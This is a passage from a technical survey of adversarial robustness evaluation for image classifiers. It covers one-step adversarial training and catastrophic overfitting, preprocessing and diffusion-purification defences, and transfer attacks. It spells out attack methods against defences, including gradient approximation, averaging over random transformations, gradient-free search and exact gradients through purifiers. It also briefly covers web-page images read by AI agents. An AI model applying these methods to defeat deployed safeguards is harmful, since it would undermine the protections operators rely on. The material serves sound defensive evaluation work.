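The transferred attacks rank the three defences in the opposite order from the rerun one-step attack, which puts ordinary adversarial training first and the larger ensemble last. Some of the increase to 43.3% reflects a real loss, because the larger ensemble saw fewer of its own one-step images during training. But the attack also regained strength, as its approximation ratio was 13% with two finished networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%.

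The training protects against attackers who have no access to the network. An Inception ResNet v2 network trained this way came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. But direct attacks that used two gradients or a random first step did about as much damage as before.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that a network trained on ImageNet with fast gradient sign images classified images attacked by the same method better than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on attacked images.

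The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its step, and the resulting pattern can reveal that label to the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label. A network trained without label leaking had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with any attack that uses the true label and suggest other one-step methods.

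Label leaking also affects a fooling ratio that counts changed labels. If accuracy rises from 76.6% to 88.7%, at least 12.1% of the images changed from a wrong label to the right one. The ratio counts each change as a success for the attack, even though the attack corrected the network's mistake.

A rerun can be unreliable even when the attack does not use the true label. The Inception v3 network in the measurements above was trained on one such attack, the least-likely-label attack, and the attack still deteriorated.

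### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training is attractive because it takes little computation. Projected gradient descent with seven steps needs seven gradients for every batch before the network's parameters can change. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that training with one step can be nearly as good, but can also fail suddenly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of projected gradient descent from 10 random starts.

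| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

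The networks that ended with zero robust accuracy had been partly robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The first kind of training gave a robust accuracy of 38.9% when they stopped it before the collapse.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) reported that around epoch 23, test accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Rerunning only the training attack would have made the defence look much stronger.

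They traced the failure to the loss of local linearity. A single gradient step finds the worst image in the budget if the gradient is the same everywhere around $x$, so they measured how well gradients at nearby points agree:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The value is 1 for a network that is linear in that region and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps the value high.

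Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent reached similar losses early in training and different losses later. In the finished network, the loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the one-step perturbation.

It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing that variety from multi-step training, making every perturbation use the full budget on every pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for the usual version. They argue instead that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. They support this with one-step training that had no randomness but used a shorter step of 7/255. It reached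 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. They stopped training early in both of these one-step runs.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), offer another account, in which the random start lets the network recover after it begins to collapse. They left out the random start and switched to projected gradient descent for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and stayed robust.

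A random start only postpones the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), found that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

### Whether later methods have solved it

On the standard datasets, the best one-step methods now come close to multi-step training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained networks with more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.5% accuracy against the attack after about 7,000 seconds of training, while LIET, a one-step method, reached 50.0% after about 2,600 seconds.

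Other methods remain unreliable. ELLE, which penalises non-linearity, averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. NuAT did as well as LIET on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.6% for LIET.

The same results show that even 50 steps of projected gradient descent can overstate the robustness of a network trained with a one-step attack. A network trained with SSAT, another one-step method, had 51.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 38.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points. The gap was under four points for multi-step training with averaged weights.

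One-step methods fail more often on harder data. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using the best settings from earlier work for each method. N-FGSM, which has an accuracy of 47.8% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, had an accuracy of 1.9% on PathMNIST under AutoAttack. Their own method, which adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss, had an accuracy of 35.5%. They also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without making results much worse elsewhere.

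Teymourian and colleagues describe the collapse as overfitting to one step size. They trained a network with steps of 8/255 and then attacked it with steps of other lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The true fooling ratio cannot fall as the budget grows, so the longer step must have passed over adversarial images that the shorter one found. Their warning measure compares the gradient used to make each training image with the gradient at the finished image. Training already computes both gradients, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under the two attacks visibly separated.

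*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports the collapse at a similarly fine scale. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step attack was useless as a check because accuracy under it rose to 86%. Three steps of 2/255 cover at most 6/255, so that attack could not use the full perturbation budget and also had too few steps.

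Pan also kept a running average of the network's parameters, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the parameters back toward the average. Pan proposed resetting the parameters to their average whenever accuracy on held-out images under the ten-step attack drops by more than eight points.

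Pan's underlying one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it, and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run kept a high accuracy on the held-out images while it lost its robustness on the test images, so the reset would not have caught it. The reset also does not rescue plain fast gradient sign training, because the average drifts there too.

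Researchers still disagree about what the network has learned when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the attack's pattern as a trigger, like the hidden signal that makes a backdoored network give a chosen answer. The second account fits label leaking well, because there the network also infers the label from the perturbation. The available remedies make collapse much rarer, but no one has shown that they prevent it in every run, so the trained network should still be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

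### Thermometer encoding

A weak training attack can have more than one step. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient attacks cannot work through it. Adversarial training with this encoding instead used seven steps of an iterated attack designed for the encoded values.

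In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the defence. They used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

| Network | The inventors' attack | Images transferred from another network | Attack with the smooth ramp |
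|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | not reported | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 67% | 30% |

The 67% was already a warning, because images transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did.

Unlike in the collapse of one-step training, the encoding itself seems to account for most of the error here, because the inventors' attack overstated accuracy by at least 50 points both with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the better attack from 0% to 30%, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47% in the same study. Because of the encoding, the defender had to train against a weaker attack, and the network ended up less robust than it would have been without the extra defence.

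### A check on multi-step training

Multi-step training could in principle have a degenerate minimum of its own. Reaching it is harder, because the gradients would have to mislead the attack at one small step after another. Uesato and colleagues tested for this with SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients. It picks a random direction $v$, in which every entry is 1 or −1, and measures how the attack's objective $J$ changes over a short distance $\delta$ on either side:

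$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v .$$

The attack averages many such estimates and uses the average to change the image. A dent much narrower than $\delta$ has little effect on the estimates, so SPSA can find adversarial images that an attack following a misleading gradient would miss.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with projected gradient descent and a budget of 8 out of 255 had 47% accuracy under that attack and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of images, so using both would lower accuracy to about 46.8%. Uesato and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive", and because SPSA was the weaker attack here, both may have missed the same images. Still, the gradient attack was stronger, as it should be when a network's gradients are informative, whereas on the one-step Inception v3 a random move had worked better than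 following the gradient.

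## Experiments on input preprocessing and retraining on transformed images

Input preprocessing, like training, can make gradients useless to an attacker. The preprocessing step may be non-differentiable, as in thermometer encoding, or randomized on each use, and it is often both. If $h$ is the network and $g$ the preprocessing, an attacker has to fool the whole system $h(g(x))$, but many evaluators have attacked only $h$.

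### How the transformations disturb a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a precise pattern of small changes, and the five transformations that Guo and colleagues tested disrupt it in different ways. Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 picture and enlarges each to full size, which shifts and stretches the pattern. Reducing the colour depth to 3 bits leaves eight brightness levels per channel, so rounding erases many of the small changes. JPEG compression at quality 75 also discards small variations.

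Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values, which a mask $m$ marks with 1, and rebuilds the picture as the $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\; \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term holds $z$ close to the pixels that were kept. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low smooths away fine, isolated changes. Image quilting replaces small patches of the attacked picture with similar 5-by-5 patches from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, and copies no pixels from the picture itself. The attacker can influence only the choice of patches.

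Retraining a network on transformed images removes many of the mistakes that the transformations cause on clean pictures. A retrained ResNet-50 correctly classified 70% of clean ImageNet photographs after quilting, compared with 76% for the ordinary network on untransformed photographs. Before retraining, cropping was the best defence. Guo and colleagues think this was partly because the ordinary network had already trained on random crops.

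### What the attacker knew

Guo and colleagues report that their best defences stop 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. They used the one-step and iterated gradient sign, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and varied which network the attacker used across experiments.

| Experiment | Network the attacker used | Network that classified | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
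| Transformation only ("gray box") | Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same network | Cropping 40–60%; total variance minimisation and quilting 30–40% |
| Transformation and retraining ("black box") | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 retrained on transformed images | Quilting 64–66% |
| Combined transformations, other architecture ("black box") | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Inception v4 | 70–72% |
| New attack after retraining ("gray box") | Retrained ResNet-50 | The same network | Quilting 31–40% |

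The attacker did not know about the transformation in any of these experiments. The "black-box" test of the retrained ResNet-50 was a replay of adversarial images generated from the ordinary network.

The two ResNet-50 results for quilting are comparable because both used perturbations averaging 6% of the picture's $L_2$ norm. When the attacker made new images on the retrained network, accuracy fell by 26 to 34 percentage points, depending on the attack. Much of the protection in the replay therefore came from using old images. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses against the new images, even though the attacker still ignored both transformations.

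Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with ensemble adversarial training. Against DeepFool, a combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting kept 51.5% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network kept 1.8%. The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of their system.

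### Carrying the attack through the preprocessing

Rounding is a simple example of a step without a useful gradient. With 3 bits per channel, the brightness levels are multiples of 1/7. A pixel at 0.60 rounds to 4/7, or about 0.571, and a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the result. The gradient is therefore zero, so an ordinary attack can't use it to choose a direction. But if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.65, it rounds to 5/7, or about 0.714, so a change of 0.05 before rounding becomes a change of about 0.14 after it.

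*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gets around this with the method it used on thermometer encoding, the backward pass differentiable approximation, which puts a differentiable substitute in place of the awkward step only when computing the gradient. Most preprocessing is meant to leave the picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

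$$\nabla_x h(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x h(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Here $h$ is the network's numerical output, not the final label. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the unrounded one. Several small steps in the same direction can add up to push a pixel over the rounding threshold. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes works much worse, because the attacker is then optimising against a different system from the one in use.

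Random preprocessing needs a different remedy. A perturbation that fools the network after one random crop may fail after the next, so the attacker aims at the average over all transformations $t$ that the defence might draw from its distribution $T$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[h(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x h(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x h(t_i(x)).$$

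In expectation over transformation, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws of the preprocessing. The attacker must be able to make draws similar to the defender's, but doesn't need to know the defender's next draw. If the preprocessing is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use an approximate gradient for each draw in the average.

Gradient-free search treats the preprocessing and the network as one sealed unit. Uesato and colleagues applied SPSA, the same method they used to check adversarial training, to the score margin

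$$J(x) = h(g(x))_{y} - \max_{j\ne y} h(g(x))_j ,$$

which is negative when the system misclassifies the image. Because SPSA compares scores a short distance apart, it can cross some rounding thresholds, so the scores change even where the gradient is zero. The drawback is cost, since the search needs far more evaluations of the system than a gradient attack does.

### Accuracy when the attack includes the preprocessing

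With these methods, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%. The perturbations averaged 1% of the image's norm, which was the smallest size Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the size in the quilting comparison. Their strongest defences had kept accuracy above 60% at that size. The new attack succeeded every time, even though it had the harder task of producing a particular wrong label chosen at random.

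This test used a standard Inception v3, so the 0% result applies to the transformations but not directly to networks retrained on transformed images. There is little reason to expect retraining to change the outcome much, because it trains the network to classify quilted or compressed photographs, none of which contain an adversarial perturbation.

Uesato and colleagues compared weaker tests with attacks on the whole system for four kinds of preprocessing. The budgets are $L_\infty$ limits.

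| Preprocessing | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the weaker test | Accuracy when attacked as a whole | Successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | Gradient-free search |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Ordinary gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Averaged gradients |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | Gradient-free search |

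The learned denoiser, by Liao and colleagues, is the clearest case of an incomplete evaluation. This neural network turns an attacked image into a cleaner one, and it had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks made without access to the defences. Liao and colleagues' "white-box" test used images made by attacking the classifier without the denoiser. Because the denoiser is fully differentiable, Uesato and colleagues could treat it and the classifier as one network and attack both with standard projected gradient descent. Their attack showed that almost all of the 75% had depended on leaving the denoiser out.

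Random resizing, which came second in the competition, enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the defence, attacked the preprocessing through only 21 fixed combinations and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Their adversarial images overfitted to those 21. Averaging the gradient over fresh random draws avoids this without going through every combination. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%, with a larger perturbation budget of 0.031, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

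PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to estimate how probable a picture is, and moves each input towards a more probable picture before classification. Song and colleagues argued that adversarial images mainly lie in regions where natural pictures are improbable. This was true of adversarial images made without knowledge of the generative model. A probability threshold that rejected 99.7% of them wrongly rejected only 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Uesato and colleagues then added the model's probability estimate to the attack's objective. The model assigned the new images higher probabilities than it assigned the originals, and the same threshold rejected none of the new images.

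Song and colleagues thought an attack through PixelDefend's long optimisation was impractical, because the gradients shrink towards zero as they pass back through it. The backward pass approximation avoids computing those gradients. With it, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced accuracy to 9%, from the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported. A different method left a similar accuracy, 10%. Even these figures may be too high, since Uesato and colleagues note that a longer search might find more adversarial images.

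### Diffusion-based purification

Newer defences replace these models with diffusion models, generative networks that turn noise into pictures in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, first mixes the input with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should mask the perturbation but leave enough of the picture for the model to restore the right object. More noise protects better but makes the model more likely to restore a different one.

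An attack through DiffPure has to average over the noise and differentiate through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so evaluators used approximations. Lee and Kim noted in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that evaluators of most defences treated an attack using an approximate backward pass as the strongest attack on the whole system.

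Gradient checkpointing makes the exact calculation possible. The attacker stores only the picture $x_t$ and the noise $z_t$ at each step, then works backwards and recomputes one denoising step $D$ at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. Without it, the calculation ran out of memory after 150 steps of a similar purifier. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier checkpointing programs, such as small mismatches between the time steps of the forward and backward calculations.

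The table compares results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifiers and test images differ between papers.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | How the images were scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate (adjoint method) | One purification | 70.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Identity on the backward pass | Average of 50 purifications | 86.1% |
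| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.0% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority vote of 10 | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any failure among 10 | 17.2% |

Du and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was half as high with exact gradients as with the identity approximation. The approximation works for JPEG compression because the output closely follows the input. A diffusion model redraws the image, so small changes to the input can affect the output in quite different ways, even if the input and output look alike. The gap was larger for a purifier that runs 1,500 random steps guided by an energy-based model, another kind of generative network. With that purifier, accuracy under attack was 49.8% with the approximation and 6.1% with exact gradients.

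### One purification or many

The range from 17.2% to 48.0% in the table comes mainly from different ways of scoring. Because the purifier is random, the system may misclassify an adversarial image on one attempt and classify it correctly on the next. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that a single test understates the risk from an attacker who submits an image repeatedly. They counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label.

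That rule can exaggerate the attack's success. If the system mislabels an image in 1% of purifications, ten purifications have about a 10% chance of producing an error, and 1,000 will almost certainly produce at least one. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times at every attack step, for up to 100 steps, and stopped at the first failure, so an image could go through as many as 1,000 purifications. The resulting 17.2% is relevant to a spam filter, which a sender can try repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence of how well the attack controls the purifier.

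Du and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration in the results reported for DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers. Its inventors had reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, but Du and colleagues measured 61.6% when they ran the attack and averaged over 50 purifications. More careful scoring can therefore raise the measured accuracy again after better gradients have lowered it.

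The two results that use exact gradients and combine many purifications are close, at 42.8% and 39.5%. *ADBM* (2024), also using exact gradients, reports 45.8% for a diffusion purifier with 100 denoising steps. All three figures are slightly below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at about the same budget. Unlike the 2017 transformations, diffusion purification seems to make attacks within the budget harder, but by much less than the first evaluations indicated.

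The protection from diffusion-based purification may come largely from its randomness rather than from removing perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knows the random draws, and concluded that the purifiers mostly evade the attack's direction and cannot clean the image. Kassis and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which an attack with exact gradients steers the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier mislabels.

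MimicDiffusion's apparent robustness came almost entirely from a missing gradient. The defence starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. An attack must differentiate through that guidance, which is itself a gradient, and standard software does not do this by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy was 92.7%. With the correct gradient, accuracy was 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7% when any failure among 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

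Kassis and colleagues designed another attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise hides less well. It reduced accuracy under a majority vote to between 0% and 3.1%. It limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest pixel change, so its results don't measure the purifiers' robustness at 8/255.

### Defences since DiffBreak

*TARO*, a defence by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), responds to these results with a different kind of purifier, which adjusts the picture repeatedly using a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. In the main test, the basic version kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65% to 66% for the adversarially trained networks.

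That test attacked the purifier and classifier together but approximated the gradient with a single step. In a smaller test on 128 images, the attack followed the full optimisation, and accuracy fell to 71.1%. This test also used a stronger set of attacks, so the better gradient may not explain the whole drop. A version that adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5% accuracy in the full test and 90.1% against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. These are the best results so far for a purifier under an attack described as complete. But MimicDiffusion's 92.7% also looked excellent until other researchers corrected the gradient, so an independent attack on *TARO* would be valuable.

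In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained a denoiser that works on both an image's pixels and its frequency components, then retrained the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10, the combination was 83% to 84% accurate under four gradient attacks. Retraining contributed 8 to 15 points of that, much as it had helped Guo and colleagues. The paper describes no attack computed through the denoiser. Because the denoiser is a neural network, an obvious test is the attack that reduced accuracy with Liao and colleagues' denoiser from 75% to 0%.

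*PurSAMERE* (2026) goes further by testing two attacks, one on the classifier alone and one by an attacker who knows the whole defence, including its random seed. The second attack still uses an approximate gradient, and Du and colleagues' results cast doubt on that choice for complicated purifiers. Exact gradients are easier to compute when the purifier has fewer steps. *NADD* (2026) uses 38 steps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, few enough for an attack through the complete process. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a nine-step purifier and found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack steps, on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly.

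An attack that uses exact gradients can still miss perturbations that would succeed. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents act on. Its attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step and averages over the noise. When the attack ran for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. At a budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. An attacker with that budget can turn every page the same shade of grey, which leaves the agent nothing to read. Unless the agent can guess correctly that often, the attack was still missing successful perturbations.

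### When an attacker may not know about the preprocessing

Guo and colleagues criticise defences that assume a particular kind of attack, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Yet their own results depend on the attacker having all the network's parameters but not knowing that the system compresses or quilts its inputs. That seems unlikely if the parameters and the preprocessing code are stored together.

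The assumption is more reasonable when the attacker has to act before the defence is applied or without access to it. For example, a person who posts an altered photograph may not know how a company will later resize or compress it. The 2017 competition also hid the defences from the attackers, so the learned denoiser won fairly under those rules. AdvFoolGen's JPEG and bit-depth scores belong to this setting too.

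An attacker can learn much more from a service that answers queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that any convincing evaluation give the attacker query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. With query access, gradient-free search can work without any knowledge of the preprocessing if the service returns a score for each label. This kind of attack is harder if the service returns only the top label.

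Defenders can more reasonably keep random draws secret than the method, because they can make each draw after the image arrives. The averaging attack does not need to know the draws, and it still defeated random resizing. A secret database of quilting patches might offer more protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that quilting may be stronger when the attacker does not know the exact process.

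Keeping the choice of purifier secret seems to protect less. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker the exact classifier but not the purifier in front of it. This was much like the gray-box setup of 2017, but the attacker now expected a purifier and computed the adversarial images through a publicly available one. At a budget of 4/255, the images fooled systems with other filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers 80.4% of the time on average.

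## Experiments that attack a defended network through a different network

In a transfer attack, an attacker computes images on a public surrogate and uses them against a target whose parameters are secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give a practical reason to study such attacks. An owner can hide a network's parameters and limit queries to it, but neither measure stops an image that works the first time. Evaluators also use transfer attacks to detect gradient masking, as they did in networks trained with one-step adversarial training.

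The result depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Suppose the attacker has a small $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$ and moves the image along the surrogate's gradient. If $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the losses of the surrogate and the target, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s}{\|\nabla L_s\|_2}\cdot\nabla L_t \;=\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla L_t\|_2\,\cos\theta ,$$

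where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack has $\cos\theta = 1$, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that transfers. In the earlier example with two linear classifiers, the cosine was 0.8, which is why the old direction needed a step 1.25 times as long. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured this alignment between classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. The better the gradients aligned, the more closely the transferred perturbation matched one computed on the target itself.

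Two networks with the same architecture can have very different gradients. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. The resulting images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% to 2.2% of the time, while projected gradient descent run directly on the adversarially trained network fooled it on 32.2% of images.

### Defended and undefended surrogates

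Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. The defended networks came from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and 68 undefended and 17 defended networks on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. For each dataset, the researchers used several undefended surrogates and three defended ones, the least robust, the median and the most robust in the ranking.

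The table gives the average increase in error over the clean error, in percentage points.

| Targets | Clean error | Undefended surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Most robust defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
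| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

On average, defended surrogates worked better than undefended ones against defended targets and worse against undefended targets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) tested 13 attacks on eight ImageNet defences and also found that success depended on how well the surrogate's robustness matched the target's. The most advanced attacks had limited success even against simple adversarial training.

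BIA and SSAH did not always follow this pattern. On ImageNet, both did slightly better against defended targets when the surrogate was undefended, but neither added more than 1.5 points. SSAH was also an exception on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, where it added 3.3 points with undefended surrogates and 5.1 to 9.7 points with defended ones.

The most informative exception is LGV, which added 89.5 points on undefended CIFAR-10 targets when it used the most robust surrogate, almost as much as the 92.5 it added with undefended surrogates. LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the surrogate's robustness. If so, the surrogate was no longer a defended network when the attack used it.

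Fenaux and colleagues also conclude that a defended surrogate's robustness hardly matters. They took one CIFAR-10 network from each tenth of the ranking and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real, fairly strong relationship. The least robust surrogate had the lowest average against defended targets on both datasets, so the question remains open.

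### How the surrogate changes the ranking

Fenaux and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. Their results for the 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets show how much the choice of surrogate affects the comparison between attacks. The figures are again added error in percentage points, with each attack's rank among the nine.

| Attack | Undefended surrogates | Median defended surrogate |
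|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.6 (1st) | 10.1 (5th) |
| Admix | 4.3 (2nd) | 15.6 (3rd) |
| PGN | 3.7 (3rd) | 16.0 (2nd) |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 (4th) | 17.2 (1st) |
| AutoAttack | 1.6 (6th) | 12.8 (4th) |

OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed copies of an image, looks like the best attack on defended networks when the surrogates are undefended. With the defended surrogate, it drops to fifth, and VNI-FGSM, a refined version of the iterated gradient sign method, ranks first with five times its earlier effect. The ranking from undefended surrogates was also weak evidence, because only 1.2 points separated its top four attacks.

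The surrogate can also determine whether input diversity, a standard refinement, helps or hurts an attack. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and most recent transfer attacks include it by default. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested it on four undefended ImageNet targets. It raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was undefended, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained. They tentatively suggest that resizing averages out noise in an undefended network's gradients, whereas an adversarially trained network's gradients have little noise to remove, so resizing only skews them.

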